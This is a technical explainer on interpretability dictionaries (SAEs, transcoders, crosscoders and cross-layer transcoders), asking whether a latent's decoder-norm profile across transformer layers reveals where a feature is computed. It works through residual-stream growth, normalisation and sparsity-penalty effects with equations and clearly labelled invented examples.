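# Latents shared across layers and the problem of locating where a feature is computed

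## Background: carrying a feature, computing a feature, and latents that span layers

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work on language models describes the network's internal state in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this token names a US state" (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit). Single neurons rarely correspond to single features, so researchers train a second, simpler model, called a sparse dictionary, on the network's internal activity, hoping each unit it learns will represent one feature. Such a unit is called a *latent*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "feature" for the learned unit, but it helps to keep the two words apart because a latent can match several features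 or none.

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the same feature tends to appear at many of them. Two dictionary designs from the AI company Anthropic, the crosscoder and the cross-layer transcoder, use a single latent to represent a feature across many layers, mainly because this gives a simpler picture of the network's circuits. But it also leaves unclear where the feature was computed. If a latent spans layers 5 to 20, layer 5 may have computed the feature and the other fifteen layers just carried it. Layers 5 to 8 may have computed it together. Or layer 8 may have computed it from a different feature at layer 5, and the latent combines the two.

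### The residual stream

The ambiguity begins with the way a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes information from layer to layer. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector. If $x^{l-1}$ is the vector at some token position on entry to layer $l$, then on exit it is

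$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^{l}$ is the attention output, computed from $x^{l-1}$ and the corresponding vectors at earlier positions, and $m^{l}$ is the MLP output, computed from $x^{l-1} + a^{l}$. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as central to mechanistic work:

$$x^{l} = x^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a^{k} + m^{k}\right).$$

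The state at any depth is the token's initial embedding $x^{0}$ plus everything the sublayers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and researchers commonly speak of sublayers "reading from" it and "writing to" it. In the Pythia family, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP does not see the attention output of its own layer (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The state in these models is still the sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs.

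Suppose the MLP of layer 5 writes a vector $v$. If no layer in between acts on $v$, the sum at layer 20 still contains it. This is *persistence*, and it requires no computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that a written direction stays until a later sublayer adds a component that cancels it. However, sublayers read a normalised copy of the stream, which for a given input is roughly the stream divided by a scalar. If later writes make the stream longer, $v$ remains in the sum at full length but makes up a smaller share of what the next sublayer reads.

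Cancellation does happen, so we can't assume that whatever enters the stream stays there to the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer transformer and identified attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested such "memory management" and, according to the blog version of Janiak and colleagues' paper, speculated that heavy demand on the stream's limited bandwidth might cause it. This one small model doesn't show how common the behaviour is in large ones.

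### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A common working assumption is that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that the network's state is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) emphasizes two properties of this idea, that features combine by addition and that scaling represents a feature's intensity. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, so a readout along one picks up some interference from the others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear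 decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when a network has neurons to spare.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the basic tool for pulling superposed features apart. It takes the activation vector $x$ at one place in the network, computes a much longer vector of latent activations, and rebuilds $x$ from those:

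$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ that pushes most activations to zero on any given token. Shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the length of each decoder vector is usually fixed at one. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in their random seed often have fewer than half their latents in common, which is a reason not to assume that latents are features without further evidence.

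A *transcoder* uses the same two equations as an SAE, but its encoder reads an MLP's input and its decoder is trained to produce that MLP's output. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE represents the activations at one point in the model. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, fidelity and ease of interpretation. Transcoders also make it simple to describe connections between latents in different layers. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. Training one transcoder for every MLP in a model produces a set of *per-layer transcoders* (PLTs). Each PLT latent belongs to exactly one layer, which makes PLTs a natural comparison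 for latents that span several layers.

### Crosscoders and their causal variants

Persistence is awkward for any tool that treats layers separately. An SAE at layer 6 will learn a latent for the feature that layer 5 wrote, an SAE at layer 7 will learn another, and so on up the stack. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed to learn the feature once. Their *crosscoder* reads the residual stream at every layer in a chosen set and adds the readings together before the nonlinearity:

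$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^{l} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big).$$

It then reconstructs every one of those layers from the same $f$, with separate decoder weights for each:

$$\hat{x}^{l} = W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ in the second equation has no layer index, so on a given token, latent $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ that applies at every layer. The decoder vector $W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ differs between layers, but training fixes it for all inputs. So if a latent contributes three times as much to layer 12 as to layer 6, it does so on every token where it is active. Suppose the network computes that "Texas" names a US state by layer 4 but needs until layer 12 for "Georgia", which is also a country. A single crosscoder latent for "names a US state" cannot represent this difference, because changing its activation scales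 its contribution to every layer by the same factor.

The training loss sums the reconstruction error over layers and adds a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \big\| x^{l} - \hat{x}^{l} \big\|^{2} + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x) \sum_{l} \big\| W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec},i} \big\|.$$

Here the decoder vectors can have any length, and the penalty weights each activation by the sum of that latent's decoder lengths over all layers. This prevents the model from evading the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, and it lets the lengths differ from layer to layer. The list of these lengths is the latent's *decoder-norm profile*, the usual evidence for where a latent is located. Lindsey and colleagues also consider penalising the square root of the summed squares, as if all the decoder vectors formed one long vector. At the same activation, a latent with a decoder vector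 of length 1 at each of nine layers incurs nine times the penalty of a latent with a length-1 vector at one layer under the plain sum, but only three times the penalty under the square root. They used the plain sum throughout, and suggest the alternative for cases where finding layer-specific latents does not matter.

They trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. It reached a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which they take as a sign of much redundant structure across layers. But at large budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the separate SAEs to reach a given loss. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary work, like a talk at a lab meeting.

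This basic crosscoder is *acausal*. Its encoder reads late layers as well as early ones, so a latent's activation can depend on layer 18 even though the latent also helps to reconstruct layer 1. In the network itself, layer 1 is computed before layer 18 and cannot depend on it. An acausal latent summarizes the layers after they have all been computed, so no layer could have used the latent's activation during the computation.

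A *weakly causal* crosscoder restricts the encoder. In the version Lindsey and colleagues focus on, each latent has a home layer. It reads the residual stream only there and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. The weakly causal crosscoder fell behind the acausal one by a factor of three to four in dictionary size, but for a given amount of training computation it did slightly better than the acausal one and slightly worse than separate SAEs.

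A *strictly causal* crosscoder goes further and no longer reconstructs its own input. The main example is the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), which Ameisen and colleagues later developed into a full method for tracing circuits. Write $\tilde{x}^{l}$ for the residual stream as the MLP of layer $l$ receives it. The latents of layer $l$ have activations

$$f^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, \tilde{x}^{l}\big),$$

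where JumpReLU lets a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $l$ combines contributions from the latents of that layer and of every earlier one:

$$\hat{m}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k \to l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f^{k}.$$

The loss is the squared error $\sum_l \|\hat{m}^{l} - m^{l}\|^{2}$ plus a sparsity term, $\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\|W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\, f^{l}_i\big)$, where $c$ is a constant and $W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of latent $i$. The norm of this concatenated vector is the square root of the sum of the squared per-layer norms, so a latent that writes to many layers is penalized less than it would be if the per-layer norms were simply added. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, and with up to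 30 million on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Design | Encoder reads | Decoder reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations at one site | the same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | MLP input at layer $l$ | MLP output at layer $l$ |
| Acausal crosscoder | residual stream at every covered layer | residual stream at every covered layer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | residual stream at layer $l$ | residual stream at layer $l$ and all later layers |
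| Cross-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | residual stream at layer $l$ | MLP outputs at layer $l$ and all later layers |

The last column matters because a latent's long reach means different things depending on which tool produced it. A crosscoder on the residual stream reconstructs running totals, while a CLT reconstructs the individual additions to them. If layer 5 writes a feature and every later layer leaves it unchanged, the crosscoder latent still needs a decoder vector at each later layer, because the feature is part of each of those totals. An ideal CLT latent would need a decoder vector only at layer 5.

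The CLT's targets also exclude attention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that strictly causal crosscoders of this kind cannot capture what attention layers compute. Ameisen and colleagues keep the model's own attention and hold its pattern fixed when they analyse a particular prompt.

### How one feature comes to be present at many layers

For practical purposes, a feature is present at a layer if one can read its value from the residual stream there. A feature can come to be present across many consecutive layers in several quite different ways.

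The simplest way for a latent to span layers is persistence. One layer writes the feature along some direction, and the residual connection carries it upwards. Its direction and length stay the same in the running sum because the later layers contribute nothing to it.

A later sublayer may also relay the feature, reading it and writing it again along a different direction without changing what it means. Lindsey and colleagues found some support for this with a crosscoder whose encoder read only the stream entering an MLP, while its decoders reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. They looked at latents with substantial decoder vectors on both sides (between 30 and 70 per cent of the total length on the output side, a range they call arbitrary). The input and output directions of these latents were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely.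 They interpret this to mean that MLPs pass many features along without nonlinear modification but on a different axis. That would explain why the decoder directions in their 18-layer crosscoder drift so much with depth. The correlation by itself does not exclude the possibility that the MLP wrote a different feature that happens to be active on the same tokens.

A third possibility is amplification, in which one layer produces the feature on its own and a later layer detects it and adds more along the same direction. This might be useful because a fixed write becomes smaller relative to the residual stream as the stream grows.

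Then there is joint construction, which Lindsey and colleagues call *cross-layer superposition*. Superposition within a layer spreads a feature over many neurons. Those neurons need not all sit in the same layer. To see how this could work, leave attention aside and follow the stream through two MLPs:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l-1} + m^{l}\big(x^{l-1}\big) + m^{l+1}\big(x^{l-1} + m^{l}(x^{l-1})\big).$$

The second MLP receives everything the first one received, plus the first one's output. If the neurons that matter for some feature barely respond to that extra part, the last term is nearly $m^{l+1}(x^{l-1})$. The two outputs then add up as the two halves of a single MLP with twice as many neurons would. Lindsey and colleagues describe these layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. They argue that this arrangement is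 natural in a deep model, which may well have more layers than a given computation has steps, because it would let the network use spare depth as extra width. Something similar may happen outside the MLPs. In an informal update, Anthropic's interpretability team reported evidence of attention representations that extend across layers.

Amplification and joint construction can have the same effect on the residual stream. Suppose layer 2 adds two units along a feature's direction, layer 3 adds one, and layer 4 adds none, giving running totals of 2, 3, and 3. If layer 3 added its unit in response to the two already there, it amplified the feature. If it used the same inputs as layer 2 and would have added its unit regardless, the two layers built the feature jointly. The cases differ only in whether layer 3's write depends on layer 2's, which can't be determined from the totals. Lindsey and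 colleagues find that many latents in their data gain strength gradually over several layers. They call this consistent with cross-layer superposition but also with one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it, and they suggest using circuit analysis to decide between the two.

Finally, a network might erase a feature and compute it again. Janiak and colleagues found heads that do the erasing. The recomputing is conjecture, but the architecture allows it, because the token embedding and other early writes may still be in the stream for a later layer to use. The feature would then be present, absent for some layers, and present again, with two separate origins.

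These histories all concern one feature, whereas a *multi-step circuit* involves at least two. One layer produces an intermediate feature, and a later layer uses it to produce a feature with a different meaning. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the 18-layer model must complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their reconstruction, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the first letter of each word in its proper position, and these in turn feed latents that promote "DAG" as a whole. The latents for the word "Digital" and for saying "DAG" have different meanings, and their order matters because the later step uses the result of the earlier one. In cross-layer superposition, swapping the two layers' contributions would make little difference, since neither needs the other.

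A crosscoder's dictionary can blur the distinction between carrying a feature and computing a new one, even though the distinction is clear in principle. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats features at different layers as the same if they are active on the same data, whereas an earlier method by Yun and colleagues required them to keep the same direction. This lets a single latent follow a relayed feature as its direction changes, but it also makes two distinct features with the same firing pattern look like one. For example, an early feature for the word "Texas" and a later one for the state of Texas would be active on nearly the same tokens of ordinary text. The problem would be worse for an intermediate feature that almost always leads to the same successor. In such cases the sparsity penalty favours a single latent, with one decoder direction at the early layers and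 another at the late ones, which would look just like a relayed feature.

### What "computed at layer l" means

Asking where a feature arises requires a criterion that does not depend on any dictionary. One workable criterion is that a feature is *computed at layer l*, for a given token position, if a component of that layer writes it into the residual stream and removing that write removes the feature downstream. The second condition is a version of the necessity test that Barez and colleagues recommend for SAE latents, which is to ablate the latent (set it to zero) and check whether the concept disappears from the model's responses. If the concept remains, they suggest, the model can probably express it by a redundant route.

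When the stream merely carries a feature, the criterion picks out the one layer that wrote it, as expected, because deleting that write removes the feature. The criterion also generally picks out the layer where a feature first appeared when a later component relays or amplifies it. If the relay or amplifier responds only to the feature itself, deleting the original write leaves it with nothing to respond to, and the feature disappears at every later layer. Deleting the relay's write removes only the copy along the new direction, so the feature survives along the old one unless another component has cleared it there. Deleting the amplifier's write leaves the feature weaker but still present.

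In a multi-step circuit, the same test must apply to each feature separately. If layer 5 computes an intermediate feature and layer 8 turns it into the final one, removing layer 5's write also removes the final feature. But layer 5 did not compute the final feature, because it never wrote it. The first half of the criterion, that a layer must write the feature, is needed because ablation alone would credit the final feature to every layer it depends on, all the way down to the token embedding.

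A feature that several layers build jointly has no single layer of origin. If layers 5, 6 and 7 each contribute a third of a feature, removing any one contribution leaves two thirds. If that is enough for later layers to respond, the feature survives each removal, and no layer meets the criterion. If later layers need more than two thirds, each removal abolishes the feature, and all three layers meet the criterion. The result therefore depends on a threshold somewhere downstream, not on how the feature was made. It is more sensible to say that layers 5 to 7 computed the feature together, and to test this by removing all three contributions at once.

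A similar adjustment is needed when the network erases a feature and later recomputes it. Removing the first write eliminates the feature up to the point where the network would have erased it anyway. After that, a later layer may compute it again from the same inputs the first write used. Each write is the feature's origin for a different range of layers, so the question of which layer computes the feature has two correct answers.

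Because the criterion applies to a given token position, it can also identify the layer where a feature arrived rather than the layer where it was first computed. An attention head can copy a feature from one token to another. The head then satisfies both parts of the criterion at the receiving position, although the network may have computed the feature several layers earlier at a different token. Finding the layer of first computation requires following the attention back to its source and applying the test again there.

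The criterion therefore rests on what each component writes and what depends on that write. An acausal crosscoder latent has one activation per token, encoder vectors that combine readings from early and late layers, and a decoder vector for each layer that is the same for every input. A CLT latent reads from one known layer and helps predict a known set of later MLP outputs. Neither includes ablation results. Given one latent that spans a dozen layers, which of these histories can a researcher tell apart?

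## What a decoder-norm profile measures

A latent's decoder-norm profile measures how much of each layer's residual stream the crosscoder reconstructs from that latent. Computing it requires no data and no run of the model. Identifying the layer that computed the feature takes several more steps, even though the profile looks like a picture of the feature appearing and fading.

### From decoder vectors to an onset layer

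Write $d_i^{l}$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $l$. To compare latents of different overall size, researchers usually divide each profile by its own largest entry:

$$\rho_i^{l} = \frac{\|d_i^{l}\|}{\max_k \|d_i^{k}\|}.$$

Doubling all of a latent's decoder vectors while halving its activation changes neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty, so only the ratios of its decoder norms between layers are informative.

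The onset layer is the first layer at which $\rho_i^{l}$ reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if the profile over six layers is 0.05, 0.15, 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 0.9, the onset is layer 2 for a threshold of 0.1 and layer 4 for a threshold of 0.5, while the peak is at layer 5. The method does not determine which threshold is correct.

Dividing by the maximum also makes the onset depend on later layers. Suppose layer 3 writes a feature with length 1 and layer 15 amplifies it to length 12. The rescaled profile is then about 0.08 from layer 3 to layer 14, so a threshold of 0.1 puts the onset at layer 15, although the feature has been in the stream since layer 3.

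### Profiles in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the rescaled profiles of 50 randomly sampled latents from their 18-layer crosscoder, which they describe as representative. Most of the latents peak at one layer and weaken on both sides of it. Sometimes the drop is sudden, which indicates a latent confined to a few layers. More often it is gradual, and many latents keep a substantial norm across most or all of the model. They also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, and the loss fell roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. That fits with latents varying widely in how many layers they span.

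Long spans are less surprising given how similar a model's residual streams are at different depths. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured this similarity with a number that equals the number of layers $L$ if the streams are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same up to rotation and scale. They proved that the number is $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 at any depth, if every layer writes an equally large update that is uncorrelated with every other update. Accumulation alone therefore makes the streams similar, even when each layer contributes something new. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested fell below this value, by 20 to 44 per cent, and they attribute most of the shortfall to correlation between the updates of different layers. Their measure compares whole states, averaged over passages of text, so it can't show whether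 the correlated updates concern the same features, but the results suggest that a crosscoder would find many long latents in almost any transformer.

The directions of the decoder vectors are more informative. In the 18-layer model, they are much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drift substantially, even across layers where the norm stays high. Lindsey and colleagues show one latent whose direction drifts over about as many layers as its norm takes to decay, another whose direction barely moves while its norm is appreciable, and a third that persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly. They conclude that residual connections are not just passively relaying these features.

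Many of the 50 profiles rise over several layers before they peak. Lindsey and colleagues caution that this pattern is consistent with amplification as well as joint construction. Working out what each layer must have written to produce a profile helps determine what we can conclude from it.

### What a block must have written

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines the contribution of a block, or layer, as the residual stream after the block minus the stream before it. A crosscoder that covers both sites reconstructs both streams, so the difference between the two reconstructions estimates the contribution.

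Normalisation adds a complication. Lindsey and colleagues normalised the activations of each layer separately before training, so that every layer would count about equally in the loss. Suppose they did this by dividing every vector from layer $l$ by a constant $s_l$, such as the average length of the stream there. In the network's own units, the crosscoder's account of layer $l$ is then

$$x^{l} = s_l\Big(\sum_i f_i\, d_i^{l} + b^{l}\Big) + \varepsilon^{l},$$

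where $b^{l}$ is the decoder bias and $\varepsilon^{l}$ is whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Subtracting the same expression for layer $l-1$ gives

$$a^{l} + m^{l} = \sum_i f_i\big(s_l\, d_i^{l} - s_{l-1}\, d_i^{l-1}\big) + \big(s_l b^{l} - s_{l-1} b^{l-1}\big) + \big(\varepsilon^{l} - \varepsilon^{l-1}\big).$$

The activation $f_i$ factors out because it is the same at both layers. Latent $i$'s share of the block's update is therefore its activation times the difference between its two decoder vectors, with the normalisation undone:

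$$f_i\,\Delta_i^{l}, \qquad \Delta_i^{l} = s_l\, d_i^{l} - s_{l-1}\, d_i^{l-1}.$$

If $\Delta_i^{l}$ is zero, the crosscoder attributes none of that block's computation to the latent, and the feature just persists. Otherwise, the block added to the feature, removed part of it or changed its direction.

A norm profile contains only part of what this formula needs. Let $R^{l} = s_l\|d_i^{l}\|$ be the length of the decoder vector in the network's own units, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the vectors at the two layers. Then

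$$\|\Delta_i^{l}\|^2 = (R^{l})^2 + (R^{l-1})^2 - 2R^{l}R^{l-1}\cos\theta.$$

Without the angle, we can only bound the length of the write between $|R^{l} - R^{l-1}|$ and $R^{l} + R^{l-1}$. If the two lengths are equal, the write could be anywhere from zero to twice as long as the feature.

Comparing a latent's full decoder vectors at two sites also has limits. The sites have to be neighbours, because otherwise the difference between the vectors includes everything the blocks in between did. The difference also combines the effects of a block's attention and MLP, unless the crosscoder includes a site between them. Reconstruction errors matter more for the difference than for either layer alone. Suppose the stream has length 100 at both layers, the update has length 20, and the reconstruction error at each layer has length 30, which leaves only 9 per cent of the squared length unexplained.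 The two errors cancel if they are nearly identical, but if they are unrelated, their difference has a length of about 42, more than twice that of the update. A crosscoder can therefore fit every layer well and still describe the individual writes badly, so it would be worth checking how well the differences add up to the real updates before relying on them.

### Four worked illustrations

The numbers in these four cases are invented. Each case follows one latent, with activation 1, across three consecutive layers in a crosscoder that reconstructs perfectly. The feature is absent before the first of these layers.

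| Illustration | Profile over three layers | Length written by each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One layer writes the feature; the stream grows 25% a layer | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2. Two layers each write half, from the same inputs | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3. One layer writes half; the next reads it and doubles it | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4. One layer writes the feature; the next turns it by 60 degrees | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

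In case 1, the first layer writes a vector of length 1 and no later layer changes it. The stream gets 25 per cent longer at each step, so the normalising constants are in the ratio 1 to 1.25 to 1.5625. Dividing by them turns a constant length into 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which looks like the profile of a feature that the network is gradually erasing. Multiplying the constants back in gives 1, 1 and 1, and the differences after the first layer vanish. For a normalised profile to stay at 1, 1, 1 in this stream without the feature changing direction, later layers would have to add 0.25 and then about 0.31 to it. A flat normalised profile is therefore evidence that later layers kept writing to the feature, although it looks as if they added nothing.

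Case 2 is joint construction and case 3 is amplification, yet their numbers are identical. The decoder vectors are equal in length and direction, so undoing the normalisation and taking differences doesn't distinguish the cases. A larger dictionary or a lower reconstruction error wouldn't either, since the crosscoder is already correct in both. Deleting the first write and checking whether the second still occurs would tell them apart.

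In case 4 the stream has constant length, so normalisation has no effect. The second layer turns the feature's direction by 60 degrees and leaves its length at 1. Since $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, the squared length of the write is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The second layer has therefore written a vector as long as the feature itself, yet the norm profile is the same as if it had left the feature unchanged. The decoder vector goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.87)$, so the layer removed half of the old component and added 0.87 in a new direction. It may have moved part of the feature onto another axis, or it may have partly cleared the feature and added a different one that fires on the same tokens.

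Growth and rotation can also combine. Suppose a feature of length 1 stays in place, a later layer adds a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it, and the stream grows by 25 per cent in the same step. The sum has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.5625} = 1.25$, which normalisation scales back to 1. The profile is flat although the direction has turned by 37 degrees, but this time the layer removed nothing. So the drift Lindsey and colleagues found at layers with high norms need not involve erasure.

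Normalising by a constant leaves angles unchanged, so it cannot have caused the drift. But the drift doesn't establish that layers rewrite the feature. A decoder vector reflects everything that tends to be in the residual stream when the latent is active, so its direction will change if accompanying features appear or disappear, even when the feature itself stays the same.

### How fast residual streams grow

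How often real profiles resemble case 1 depends on how fast real residual streams grow. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the stream in a range of models and found that it grows exponentially over long runs of layers. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the length rises by about 4.5 per cent a layer from layer 5 to layer 41, a total increase by a factor of 4.9. If layer 5 wrote a feature and no later layer changed it, its normalised length at layer 41 would be about a fifth of its original value.

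The residual stream grows faster in other models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers it analyses, the streams lengthen by factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4, so a feature that persists unchanged would shrink to between 23 and 67 per cent of its initial normalised length. The 25 per cent in case 1 is high but within the measured range.

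Heimersheim and Turner were surprised to find that the norm of the stream falls across layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI. In a shrinking stream, the error in case 1 reverses, and the normalised profile of a feature that merely persists rises, much as it would if several layers were building the feature up.

The reasons for the growth affect what a declining profile means. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) starts from a simple model in which every layer adds an independent vector of length 1. After $L$ layers the expected squared length is $L$, so a new layer has to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to match the existing stream, for instance to overwrite it. If layers kept writing independent unit vectors, the stream would grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{41/5} \approx 2.9$ between layers 5 and 41, less than the 4.9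 in GPT2-XL. Later layers in GPT2-XL must therefore write longer vectors or write along directions already in use. Heimersheim and Turner found that the model's attention and MLP outputs do grow with depth, and that part of this growth is built into the weights. They also found that independent additions would not produce enough growth, so the outputs must correlate with the stream they are added to.

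Their preferred explanation, which they present as a guess, is that a sublayer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't include an old feature's true length, so cancelling that feature exactly is difficult. It is easier to outweigh the old feature by making new ones 4.5 per cent larger. If that is right, the decline in case 1 is a real loss of influence, even though no layer has removed anything. The normalised profile then approximates how prominent a feature is in the next sublayer's input, while the profile with the normalisation undone is the one to use for finding writes.

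Undoing the normalisation is straightforward if one constant per layer suits every input. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) gives some evidence that it does. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the product of all layers' growth ratios varied by less than 4 per cent between inputs. But that figure may hide large differences between tokens of the same input, and the first token is a well-known exception. Gahtan and colleagues report that its norm spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. If that factor is relative to ordinary tokens, the spike raises the average norm over a text of 1,000 tokens by about 31 per cent and the root mean square by a factor of almost ten. A crosscoder that normalised by root mean square would then show ordinary latents at about a tenth of their proper size at that layer. Anyone who has kept the constants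 can reverse this afterwards, but it is simpler to leave the first token out when computing them.

Some of the decay after the peak in the 18-layer profiles could therefore be an effect of scale. If the stream grew at GPT2-XL's rate, a feature that the first layer writes and no later layer changes would have 47 per cent of its initial normalised length by layer 18. At GPT-2 small's rate, it would have 17 per cent. Growth in the stream cannot explain the rise before the peak, because it reduces normalised lengths. Where the stream is growing, a rising profile means that the latent's decoder vectors get longer with depth even before normalisation.

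### Onsets that are too early or too late

An onset layer can be wrong in either direction, and training can cause both errors at once. A small calculation shows how. Fix the latent's activation at 1 on the tokens where it is active, and look at one layer and one direction. Let $t$ be the strength with which that direction is present, which may vary between tokens, and let $c$ be the length of decoder vector that training chooses along it. If no other latent helps to reconstruct this direction, training minimises the average of $(t - c)^2$ plus the penalty $\lambda c$, and the solution is

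$$c = \max\big(0,\ \bar{t} - \lambda/2\big),$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average of $t$ over the latent's active tokens. The decoder learns the average content of the stream on those tokens, less a fixed deduction.

The average produces onsets that are too early. Suppose layer 8 computes "names a US state", but from layer 3 onwards the stream contains a cruder feature such as "is a place name", which the network has detected by then for 60 per cent of the state names. An acausal crosscoder reads layer 8 and later layers, so its latent for US states can fire on exactly the right tokens. At layer 3, $\bar{t}$ for the place-name direction on those tokens is 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the decoder vector has length 0.45 at layer 3 and 0.85 from layer 8 on, where the finished feature has strength 1. The rescaled value at layer 3 is 0.53, so even a threshold of 0.5 puts the onset five layers before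 the network computes the feature. The early decoder vector is a valid reconstruction, but it describes a precursor. A dictionary with a separate latent for place names would reduce the problem, since that latent would account for some of the same direction.

The deduction can also make an onset appear too late. Suppose instead that layer 4 computes the feature but writes it with strength 0.1, and layer 8 amplifies it to 1. At layer 4 the average is below $\lambda/2 = 0.15$, so the decoder vector there is exactly zero and no threshold on its norm can identify layer 4 as the origin. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this kind of shrinkage to zero in crosscoders that compare two models. A late onset can also arise without shrinkage, if other latents already reconstruct the feature at the early layers.

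With the same penalty, a precursor that isn't the feature can therefore pass a threshold of 0.5 while the feature itself is missed. Lowering the threshold lets in more precursors and doesn't recover the feature's faint write. Decoder norms also don't show which layers determine the latent's activation, because the encoder computes it. *fmxcoders* (Nicolaou, 2026) reports that crosscoder latents whose decoder norms are spread evenly over the layers get their activation from only one or two layers on average.

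### How the penalty shapes the profile

The fixed deduction of $\lambda/2$ arises because the penalty sums the decoder norms. Using the square root of their summed squares instead produces profiles with a different shape.

For a latent with decoder lengths $r^{1}, \dots, r^{L}$ and activation 1, the effect on each length comes from the derivative of the penalty:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r^{l}}\,\lambda\sum_k r^{k} = \lambda, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial r^{l}}\,\lambda\sqrt{\sum_k (r^{k})^2} = \lambda\,\frac{r^{l}}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r^{k})^2}}.$$

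The plain sum pulls every layer's decoder vector towards zero equally hard, whatever its length, so short vectors shrink to zero. Under the square root, the pull is proportional to the vector's length, so it weakens as the vector shrinks.

Suppose a feature's average strength at four successive layers is 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1, again with $\lambda = 0.3$. The plain sum produces lengths of 0, 0.35, 0.85 and 0.85, which rescale to 0, 0.41, 1 and 1, so the faint start of the profile is lost. The square root multiplies all four strengths by the same factor, about 0.9, so rescaling restores the original 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.

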